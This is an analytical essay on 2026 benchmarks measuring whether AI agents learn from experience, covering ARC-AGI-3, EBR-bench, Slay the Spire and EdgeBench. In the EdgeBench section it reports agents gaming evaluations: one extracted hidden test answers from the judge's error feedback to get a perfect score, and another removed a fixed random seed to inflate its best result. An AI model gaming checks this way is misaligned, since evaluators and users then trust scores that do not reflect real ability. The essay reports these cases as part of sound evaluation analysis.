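Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents small machine-learning projects. In most of them, the agent has 30 minutes to write code, train a predictor on the supplied data and choose a final version. The projects form nine families, each a series of three to five projects. The families range from artificial datasets, where the researchers know exactly what carries over from one project to the next, to forecasts of traffic and electricity use. The researchers gave public datasets neutral names so that an agent couldn't recognize one and apply a solution it had read about.

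They scored the first working solution, the final one and the use of time in between. For the last of these they averaged the best score so far over the whole budget:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

B is the time budget, and best(t) is the score of the best solution submitted by time t, or zero if there is none. If two runs both end at 0.8, but one reaches that score after 3 minutes and the other after 9, they receive 0.72 and 0.56. The table gives gains from experience in points out of 100.

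| Agent's model | Final score without experience | Gain in first solution | Gain in use of time | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

All five agents used their time better with experience. A quarter of the way through the time budget, the agents with experience led those without it by 24.0 points on average, but by the deadline the lead was 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better results. Its median gain in final score was 1.3 points, so a few projects account for most of its average gain.

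Past experience mostly gave agents a faster start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner and Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6 minutes sooner, a large saving out of 30 minutes. An agent with files from earlier work can save time by copying working code, without any new insight into the problem. When Qin and colleagues removed both the head start and the quality of the first solution from the comparison, the gain turned negative for every agent.

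Another test on the energy forecasts was designed to separate insight from leftover files and code. Every project began in a fresh session, and an agent could carry over only cards summarizing its earlier experiments. Some agents received cards from the same series, some received cards from an unrelated series as a placebo, and some received none. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solution for Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by between 2.6 and 5.9 points, but these agents then made worse use of their time. For Sonnet 4.6, relevant cards made the first solution worse and the use of time better. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards raised the final score by similar amounts over no cards, so at least some of the benefit had nothing to do with what the agents had learned about energy data. For example, a card that reminds an agent to check its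 results on held-out data is useful in any series.

Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The researchers repeated the main comparison three times only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in use of time varied by up to 7.14 points. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects, and it is small next to 21 points, but it is larger than the average gains of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4. Averaging over nine families should cancel some noise, so the gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 look real, but the smaller ones are doubtful.

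These results fit with the larger gains on the database task. That task deducts points for every query, so an agent without memory loses points relearning the same things on each question and can never catch up. In the research projects, it can use the remaining 20 minutes to work out what the other agent already knew. When Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol time limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes on one family of tasks, experience improved the final score less as the limit increased. The size of a learning gain therefore depends partly on how much an agent loses by having to find things out again. That loss is large in jobs where finding out means interrupting a colleague or annoying a customer.

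### Experience or a second try

*Continual Learning Exam* seems to be a much larger test of the same thing. It has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments when it had one submission for each, and 47.7% when it received feedback after a failure and could try again. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 points.

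But the agents kept their memory in both conditions, so the 5.3 points measure the combined value of feedback and a second attempt, and some of them could come from luck on the second attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating what agents retain would take a separate comparison in which the harness returns to its starting state before every task. Until someone runs that comparison, the benchmark can't confirm or contradict the gains that Asawa and colleagues found.

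The pass rates are also easy to misread. With feedback, the best system passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks and all five in 23%. The second figure is low because an agent has to pass four other assignments before it can attempt the fifth, so the drop doesn't show that the system gets worse with experience. Of the tasks in which it reached a given assignment, the system passed the second in 66%, the third in 69%, the fourth in 85% and the fifth in 70%. These rates aren't evidence of learning either, because the tasks in which it got that far are probably the ones that suited it.

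The exam does support the finding that the harness matters a lot. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in one harness and 17% in another.

### Whether people would learn more

Comparing a stateful run with a stateless one can show that experience helps a particular system on particular tasks. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues gave their tasks to people, so their results can't show whether an employee would have learned more. Snorkel AI says work on human baselines is under way for some of the tasks.

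Without those baselines, we can't tell what share of a good learner's gain 25.4% represents, because the maximum in the formula isn't a human score. In the database task, the maximum stands for 40 correct answers with no exploratory queries, which nobody could manage in an unfamiliar database. Even someone who knew every table would normally need one query per question, which limits Claude Code's possible gain to about 92%. Someone who had to discover the tables first would fall well short of that. The agent's 43.6% would look poor if a skilled analyst gained 80%, but good if the analyst gained 40%.

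Testing people is also difficult because researchers can't wipe an analyst's memory between questions. A true stateless score for people would require a new analyst for each of the 40 questions, and several per question to even out differences in skill. A more practical design would give each analyst the whole series in a different order and compare early questions with late ones, as in the agents' learning curves. Learning scores for both people and models already exist for the board game Earthborne Rangers.

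Whether an analyst or the agent improves more could still depend on how improvement is measured. If one analyst went from 0.30 to 0.65 over the series and another went from 0.10 to 0.45, both would improve by 0.35, about the same as Claude Code. But their normalized gains would be 50% and 39%, the first above the agent's and the second below it. A fair comparison would have to report each learner's starting and final scores as well as the gain.

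## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3, Earthborne Rangers and Slay the Spire

Comparing how quickly people and models learn requires a task that is new to both. Office work is a poor choice because people have years of experience with it and models have read about most of it. Earlier knowledge helps much less in a new or little-played game, and researchers can give volunteers and the model the same rules and number of attempts.

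Ou and Burnham (2026), in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, say that models should play such a game badly at first, but nothing obvious should stop them from improving. Games that depend on eyesight are unsuitable, because many models see poorly and a bad score might only reflect that. Ou and Burnham also wanted the test for safety reasons, because developers check a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and a model that learned well on the job could acquire such abilities afterwards.

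Learning can happen within one game or across many. Someone playing a card game for the first time may find out during the first hand that aces are high, and learn over the next month when to give up an ace. Within a short game, a model can learn from what is still in its context window. Over many long games, the history no longer fits, so the model has to rely on notes or compaction. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests learning within a game and Earthborne Rangers tests learning across games, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

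### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. In one, the player has to find the controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate colored mechanisms. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try actions, work out what they do and what counts as winning, and then plan a route to the goal. The games assume only basic concepts that people have without schooling, so the text a model was trained on should be little help.

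ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline. About 500 members of the public, not selected for experience with puzzles, played the games before the launch. They earned $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and attempted about nine games per session. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. ARC Prize counts actions rather than only wins because actions measure how much experience a player needed.

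When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's Fable 5 had no published result at the time, so the jump didn't show what frontier models in general could do.

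ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Astra's scores depend on the harness and on how much reasoning the model does before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
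| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but this is true only with the Provider Adapter. The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap is almost as large at maximum effort, at 36 points, and grows to 80 points at low effort.

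Astra's weights are the same in every cell of the table, so the gap between the harnesses must come from what reaches its context window. The model can evidently learn these games, but it loses a lot when it has to put what it has learned into notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than other models' notes, and Astra invented a shorthand for them. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing and the direction it faced. But a note like this leaves out a tentative guess about what a switch does, or an idea the model has already rejected. A model that loses those may have to work them out again. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. It was also cheaper at every effort level, at about $17,000 to $23,000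 for a full run compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

In the standard harness, Astra generally did better with more reasoning, though oddly it did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Extra reasoning may let the model reconstruct what its notes left out, which is unnecessary when the earlier reasoning is still there. The comparison can't confirm this, because the Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and also handles the conversation differently. Separating the two effects would take a third harness that compacts the conversation as the Provider Adapter does but discards the reasoning.

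Which score better measures learning on the job depends on how long the job lasts. A person playing a new game remembers unspoken thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to how people play. But an agent that needs a lesson three months later will probably depend on something like notes, because it can't keep all its past reasoning available indefinitely. The standard harness is closer to that situation, and Astra still scored well below perfect with it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too, and plans to publish both kinds of result.

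### Beating the median player

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A reduction of that size would mean finishing a level in about 19 actions where the median player needed 40. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that models might solve the games but would need much more trial and error than people. ARC Prize now finds that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally finishes within the range of human efficiency.

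Half of the successful players on any level did at least as well as the median, so a model can beat the median and still be far from beating everyone. Suppose ten people try a level and six finish it, using 16, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions. The median is 35. A model that needs 25 actions beats the median by ten but loses to two of the ten people. To show that Astra is superhuman at these games by the strict standard, ARC Prize would have to compare it with the best player on each level or, better, with people who are exceptionally good at such puzzles.

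The baseline is also stricter than it looks in one respect, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. If the four people who didn't finish counted as needing more than 90 actions, the median in the example would rise from 35 to between 60 and 90. So Astra's lead over the typical member of the public is probably larger than its lead over the baseline.

Counting actions also favors a player who can think for a long time between moves. The volunteers had about ten minutes per game and earned a bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to press buttons and see what happened. A model can consider hundreds of possibilities before it acts without adding to its action count. The volunteers also had no scratch pad. In another setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and for the maze game it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats those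 results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, which is sensible because none of the volunteers could write a program to search the maze.

Even with these reservations, a model with fixed weights worked out the rules of games it had no instructions for, and used less experience than the median successful player. That is a strong counterexample to the idea that models can't learn anything really new without changing their weights. The games are still much simpler than a job. Their rules never change and each has a definite goal, which ARC Prize stresses in declining to call the result AGI. Anyone can play the public games, so developers may also have trained their models on similar ones. If they did, part of the rise since March came from practice at learning this kind of game, although that practice would not have taught the models the rules of the games ARC Prize holds back.

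### Earthborne Rangers: the first results

*Earthborne Rangers* is a board game, played almost entirely with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and deals with obstacles and hostile animals. Epoch AI built a digital version for a test called EBR-bench. Each playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25, and a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. An experienced person needs two to four hours per playthrough, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

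In the first results, published on July 1, 2026, Ou and Burnham had models play the game 10 or 30 times in a row. The researchers gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes. They also told the models that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, so the rest could be used for practice. Over 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had achieved. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they scored higher from the start.

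Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. When an animal or an obstacle tires the player, cards move from the deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, supplies and remaining time. Ou and Burnham's figures fit a simple formula for the number of rounds in a day:

R = 24 / (1 + f)

Here 24 is the number of cards in the deck, f is the average fatigue per round, and 1 is the card that each round uses up regardless of fatigue. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds. Random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, about a quarter of the way from random play to the expert. The models often pursued an objective without first dealing with the animals around them.

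The models also explored very little. Before each playthrough, players build a deck from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 basic kinds of deck. The strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest, so it makes sense to try many kinds during practice, but each model's most-used kind accounted for between 50% and 100% of its practice playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted. Better memory would not have fixed this, because an agent that does the same thing every time learns little that it could remember.

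To find out whether good notes would help, Ou and Burnham gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. At the end of July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to take, which produced a larger improvement. The small gain from the first guide therefore may not mean that the models can't make much use of notes written by someone else.

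So the models could use written advice better than their results with the first guide had suggested, provided that the advice was concrete. Their own notes were evidently much less useful to them. But following a recipe isn't the same as learning a game, and the improvement with the new guide doesn't show whether the models understood the recipe well enough to adapt when an unexpected animal turned up.

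### People play the same game

The first report relied on a single expert's recollections for its human comparison. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a follow-up study that ran from July 15 to August 15. The researchers recruited 15 people from their personal and professional networks, with varying experience of this game and of games in general. Two dropped out early, leaving 13. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for achieving at least 10 objectives or 50% for at least 15.

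The participants used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' version, with boxes and colors that made it easier to read. They had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. They could stop early if they announced beforehand that their next two would be scored. The best participant achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch AI has since removed the participants' detailed results from the benchmark's page, which now shows only their average and top score.

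This is one of the few studies in which people and models practiced the same long task under similar conditions. The participants had a good reason to try hard and enough time to play for dozens of hours. But 13 people from the researchers' circles are unlikely to be typical, and their average depends on how many of them already knew the game. The average also reflects their performance after practice, so beating it means more than beating a group of beginners.

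### The audit and the changes to the test

Epoch AI also hired Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to examine the first version. The auditors called the game "extremely well constructed" and concluded that it might measure continual learning, but that it gave models too little help to show what they could do. Models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making models reorganize their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs.

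Epoch AI chose not to warn models about compaction or make them reorganize their notes, because it wants to measure partly how well they handle these things themselves. That is defensible, but it limits what we can conclude from a poor score. An employer could easily set up an agent to tidy its notes every evening, and EBR-bench doesn't measure how well that agent would learn. Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn.

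The harness did matter a great deal. Epoch AI compared runs that compacted the history at 250,000 tokens with runs that compacted it only when the context window was about 90% full. The table shows how much compacting earlier helped or hurt each model.

| Model | Change in score | Change in objectives, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
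| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

GPT-5.5 did much better working from summaries than with a longer history in view. Fable 5 was the only model that clearly benefited from the longer history. A difference of two or three objectives is as large as the effect of the first strategy guide, so an experiment that used the wrong setting for a model could easily miss its ability to learn.

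GPT-6 Astra then reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. The card let a player avoid most of the difficulty of managing fatigue and traveling efficiently. Earlier models had used the same card but hadn't exploited its full power.

On September 22, Epoch AI banned the card. It accepted that using the card was legitimate, since the best human participant had done so, but it wanted to measure general skill at the game rather than whether a model could find one trick. It ran several other leading models without the card, and their scores hardly changed. The ban makes sense for tracking gradual improvement, but finding the strongest card in a game is a real discovery too. The ban also makes comparing newer models with the top human score unfair to the models,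 because that person used the card.

### Models begin to learn from practice

At the time of the audit, practice had not measurably improved models' scores, and some models had scored lower after it. By October, in one of Epoch AI's experimental settings, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes the change mainly to better notes, and had earlier attributed the lack of learning to poor notes.

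Ou later found that models could learn from practice "almost as much as humans" on this test. He named three models as the first to improve substantially. Opus 5.5 isn't among them despite its gain of five, possibly because that gain came from only one setting. Either way, the July finding stopped being true of frontier models within about five months.

The newer models also played with fixed weights, so fixed weights can't have been what stopped the earlier ones from learning. The newer models' better results could still come from training on similar games, which Ou and Burnham thought would probably help. They are less likely to come from memorizing the game, because a model that already knew the best decks would do well in its first two playthroughs and have less room to improve in the next eight.

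The models may still stop improving sooner than people do. Epoch AI also ran series of 18 playthroughs during the summer but dropped them in September because the extra practice added little for its cost. A person who needs dozens of playthroughs to master the game presumably keeps learning after the tenth. But the longer series ended before the October results, so they can't show where the newest models level off.

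### How Epoch AI calculates learning

The gains for models and the gains for people come from different calculations. For a model, Epoch AI runs two separate experiments. In one, the model has ten playthroughs and knows that the last two count. In the other, a fresh copy has only two playthroughs and knows that both count. The learning score is

L(model) = best of the last two in the long run − best of the two in the short run

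For people, who can't start afresh, Epoch AI uses the beginning and the end of the same series:

L(person) = best of the last two − best of the first two

The two formulas can give very different results for the same player. For example, an agent might experiment at the start of its long run and achieve 3 and 5 objectives, then finish with 10 and 12. A fresh copy that tries to score immediately might achieve 6 and 8. The formula for models measures the agent's learning as 12 − 8 = 4 objectives, while the formula for people gives 12 − 5 = 7.

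People's scores may be too high for the same reason. The participants knew that their first playthroughs didn't count, so they were free to wander around and try things. Epoch AI reviewed records of the human games and found nobody who treated the early ones as throwaways. It also expects that beginners would have scored poorly however hard they tried. Both points suggest that the inflation is modest, but neither measures it. If anything, a comparison based on these formulas understates how close models have come to people.

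Letting participants stop early has the opposite effect. A participant who quit after six playthroughs had less practice than a model that completed ten, and might have improved further. Someone who started at 17 objectives could also gain only four more, while a beginner who started at 3 could gain 18. Since the participants varied in experience, their average gain would depend partly on how many of them were experts.

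Neither calculation isolates the effect of notes, because even in the short run a model can write notes after its first playthrough and read them during its second. It also goes through several compactions in each game. The auditors had suggested switching off both notes and compaction, but Epoch AI judged that this would make such a long game impractical. The learning score therefore measures the benefit of eight more playthroughs, rather than the benefit of having a memory at all.

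Taking the better of two results also rewards unpredictable play. If a player's scores follow a bell curve with spread σ, the better of two is on average 0.56σ above the player's mean. A model that goes from a spread of one objective to a spread of three, with no change in its mean, would appear to have learned

0.56 × (3 − 1) ≈ 1.1 objectives

This could account for part of a gain of two objectives, but not for most of a gain of five. Epoch AI normally repeats each experiment only five times, so small differences between models' learning scores may also be due to chance.

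### Slay the Spire

*Slay the Spire* is a video game in which the player fights increasingly dangerous enemies with a deck of cards and adds to the deck between fights. After a defeat, the player starts over from the beginning. Someone who has lost twenty times has usually learned which cards work well together and which enemies to avoid, so the game is a good way to measure learning across attempts. But it came out nearly a decade ago, and models have been trained on a great deal of text about it.

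When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that access to lasting memory files had improved the model's performance at Slay the Spire three times as much as it had improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gave no scores with the claim, and the capabilities chapter of the system card, the technical document published with the model (Anthropic, 2026), doesn't mention the game. Without scores, readers can't tell whether the effect was small or large, because gains of 3 points for Fable 5 and 1 point for Opus 4.8 would produce the same ratio as gains of 45 and 15.

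A stronger player might also benefit more from memory without being better at writing notes, because it survives longer and sees more of the game, which gives it more to write about. Anthropic could have separated these explanations by giving each model the other's notes. If Opus 4.8 had played much better with Fable 5's notes than with its own, that would have meant Fable 5 was better at writing notes. If it had played no better, Fable 5's advantage would have come from its experience of later levels or from making better use of what it reads.

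Epoch AI later tested models on the same game with SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models read the screen and click as a person would. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win more than 90% of attempts at the easiest setting. GPT-6 Astra won 98%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra won 17%, while the other models almost never won. The best human players win an estimated 85% of attempts at that setting.

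These results are impressive for models, but they are evidence of skill rather than of learning across attempts. Results improved because newer models replaced older ones. To measure learning, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without its memory, as Anthropic did, and publish the scores.

Ou and Chen also tested the models on the sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in March 2026. Much less had been written about it, so the results give some idea of how much the models' performance on the original depends on training on text about that game.

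By October, Astra was winning 35% of its attempts at the sequel's hardest setting, twice its rate in the original. Mantell and Stewart point out that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top players win about 95% of the time there. Astra still came closer to top players in the sequel, winning more than a third as often as they did, compared with about a fifth as often in the original. If it had depended mainly on what it had read, it should have fallen further behind in the sequel, which it knew less about. The top players had also known the sequel for only seven months, so they must have carried over much of what they had learned from years of playing the original.

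## Day-long runs and everyday work

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that is closer to a long project at a job than to board and card games, which have fixed rules and a clear way to win. The researchers, from the AI group of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, gave agents 134 tasks and at least 12 hours for each. The tasks include rebuilding a published analysis of gravitational waves, changing large programs, writing machine-checked proofs and preparing financial or legal documents. Human experts needed 57.2 hours on average, and 320 at most, for the tasks where the researchers recorded their time.

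An agent works in its own workspace, where it can run tests and inspect errors any number of times. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals, but doesn't show the agent those results. According to ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a shorter account of the study, experts built more than 90% of the tasks from scratch, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

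In the July 2026 study, five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. The average scores out of 100 were 51.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, 48.4 for GPT-5.5, 39.3 for GPT-5.4, 37.4 for GLM-5.1 and 31.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stronger models have come out since.

### The curve

On a single task, an agent's score often stays flat for hours and then jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores follow a smooth curve:

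S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has spent on the task, and S(t) is its best score up to that time. Smax is the level at which the curve flattens, and tmid is the time the agent needs to get halfway there. The exponent β sets how abruptly the score rises around tmid.

Setting Smax to 55, tmid to 0.8 hours and β to 1 gives a rough fit to Opus 4.8's published averages. After two hours, for example, the formula gives

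55 / (1 + 0.8/2) = 39.3

| Hours | Formula | Opus 4.8's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| 6 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| 12 | 51.6 | 51.3 |

If β were 2 instead, the score would be 47.4 after two hours, but 11 instead of 18 after 24 minutes. Under the rough fit, another 12 hours would also add less than two points. Zhu and colleagues caution that Smax describes the period they measured and needn't be an absolute limit.

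The reported average R² is 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. An average of 134 curves that can only rise is bound to be smooth, so such a close fit is not very remarkable. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The forecasts are more useful. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with typical errors below one point, so a company could stop a run early once the expected gain no longer justified the cost.

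Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the shape. They picture a task as a network of small pieces, in which each solved piece makes its neighbors easier to solve. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, then

dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

In the equation, x is the finished work that the agent can build on, and 1 − x is the work that remains. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to do. The equation uses the logarithm of time because the researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. Solving the equation gives the curve above.

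### Learning or lucky guesses

The curve plots the best score so far, so it can't fall, and it would rise even if an agent learned nothing and kept guessing. During development, one agent playing the dungeon game *NetHack* removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501, but its average was 484.

Guessing can even produce exactly the same curve. Suppose an agent either solves a task or doesn't, and has a constant chance λ per hour of hitting on the solution, however long it has already tried. By time t, it has solved the task with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Some tasks are harder than others, so λ varies. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/tmid, the average share of tasks solved is

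1 − tmid / (tmid + t) = 1 / (1 + tmid/t)

This is the formula for the learning curve with β equal to 1, the value that fits Opus 4.8, and a ceiling of 100%. The ceiling would be lower if the agent could not do some tasks at all. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence that the agents learned anything.

A comparison with restarts is much better evidence. Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. Only the best of the six attempts counted. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of six averaged 36.1, so the model scored 6.9 points higher when it kept its experience than when it started over.

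That figure could understate learning, because the agent also learns within each two-hour attempt. It could also overstate learning, because the continuous run keeps the agent's files. An agent that needs three hours to write a working program could finish it only in the continuous run, even if it learned nothing from the judge. The researchers could have separated the effect of learning from that of keeping files by restarting the agent with its files but without its history. They ran this comparison on only one model and 17 tasks, so it can't show how much the other four models gained from experience.

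The record of one run makes it hard to believe that the gains were all luck. GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours on the gravitational-wave task, which has five separately scored parts. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by 0.1 points or more, but the improvements followed a pattern. After its early changes stopped helping, the agent saw from the judge's feedback that it was losing the most points on its curves for the speed and separation of the two black holes. It worked on those for an hour and raised that part's score from 64 to 89. Later it repaired one detector's signal, raising that part's score from 47 to 95. These parts count for 30% and 15% of the total, so the two repairs account for about 15 of the 24 points the agent gained over the run.

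An agent can also learn the wrong thing from feedback. In an early version of a task about the flow of water or air behind a cylinder, the judge returned the error on each test case. One agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from those errors, stored them in a table and got a perfect score. The best solution that used any physics scored 0.165 out of 1. The agent had improved through experience, but its table would be useless for any other cylinder. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the tasks where they found such tricks.

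### How much a longer context helps

In a 12-hour run, an agent produces far more text than fits in its context window, so the harness has to compact the history. If forgetting were the main obstacle, a larger window should help, and the benefit should grow as the run goes on and the agent has more to remember.

Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Since the gap appeared within two hours and then shrank slightly, the advantage probably came from having more of the current work in context rather than from retaining information from hours earlier. Both versions could also keep files and notes outside the window, which may have helped the version with the smaller window catch up a little.

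The same model did slightly better in Earthborne Rangers when the harness compacted its history earlier, so it isn't safe to assume that more context always helps. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a programmer needs exact details from many files, while an old board game position is mostly irrelevant once the game has moved on.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

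The study claims that agents' learning speed, defined as the number of points an agent gains in two hours, doubles about every three months. To keep existing knowledge from distorting the comparison, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored around 7 points. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is a doubling every 74 days. A line through the two best models at each date gives the slower rate of about three months.

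Newer models made more attempts, and a larger share of their submissions improved on their previous best, as one would expect if they made better use of feedback.

It is also what one would expect if they were simply better at the work, since similar first attempts don't guarantee similar ability. Two programmers' first drafts might both fail to run and get the same low score, but two hours later the stronger programmer could have a much better program, perhaps without having learned more from the error messages. A model that writes text faster would also gain more in two hours, because the researchers measured elapsed time.

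Repeating the restart experiment on each generation of models could separate these explanations. If the advantage of a continuous run over restarts also doubled every three months, the claim about learning would be well supported. Restart results exist only for Opus 4.8, so the only clear growth is in how much agents get done in two hours on unfamiliar problems. The trend also can't last long on these tasks, because a gain of 30 points could double to 60, but doubling again would exceed the top of the scale.

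### The podcast editor

Few jobs have a judge that scores 224 submissions in 12 hours. A video editor may get feedback from the boss only a few times a week, and seldom as a number. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes trying to use models for this kind of work. He had spent more than 100 hours building small tools for his podcast, for example to make automatic transcripts readable or to find clips worth posting. He rated the models' work five out of ten, even though these are short tasks that consist entirely of language, which models ought to be good at.

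He was more bothered that the rating didn't go up. He could keep rewording the instructions, but this led to far less improvement than he had seen in his human editors, who noticed small things for themselves and thought about what excited him and his audience. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it. He predicted that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

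This is one man's experience with the models of early 2025, and he kept no scores. But he is an enthusiastic user who wanted the tools to work. He was also describing a part of the job that tests with complete instructions don't cover, since an editor's boss often can't explain what he wants until he sees work he doesn't like.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that Patel had found a problem with the systems around the models, rather than with how models learn. He argued that hardly anyone had given a model all the relevant context of their job in a form it could read. He estimated that his whole newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing model's context window, though he hadn't tried it. He conceded that models without good memory features were hopeless at continual learning. But he expected that, with enough context and computing power, the result would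 look indistinguishable from continual learning, and he guessed that models would seem to adapt rapidly by 2027.

Lambert is right that the models had little to go on, but an archive of finished work is the wrong kind of context because it leaves out the paragraphs the writer rejected. Patel got his best result after he showed a model its bad paragraph next to his rewrite, and a harness could save such pairs. Two hundred pairs, with 150 words in each version, would come to 60,000 words or about 80,000 tokens, which would easily fit in a context window. Patel could then have the model edit new transcripts with and without the pairs, and choose between the results without knowing which was which. If he couldn't tell them apart, that would be strong evidence against Lambert's explanation.

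Context would become a tighter limit over a whole career. At five tokens a second, a person would take in about 1.4 billion tokens over 80,000 working hours, enough to fill a million-token context window 1,400 times. The person would forget most of it, so a model wouldn't need to keep every word to do as well.

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, disagreed about how often learning is the obstacle. He thought agents failed at most useful tasks because they were bad at acting on their own or were confused. Even in software, where they had plenty of text to work with, they couldn't match a person given three hours. He conceded that podcast editing might be an exception, and suggested that a little more training on examples might already have fixed Patel's problem.

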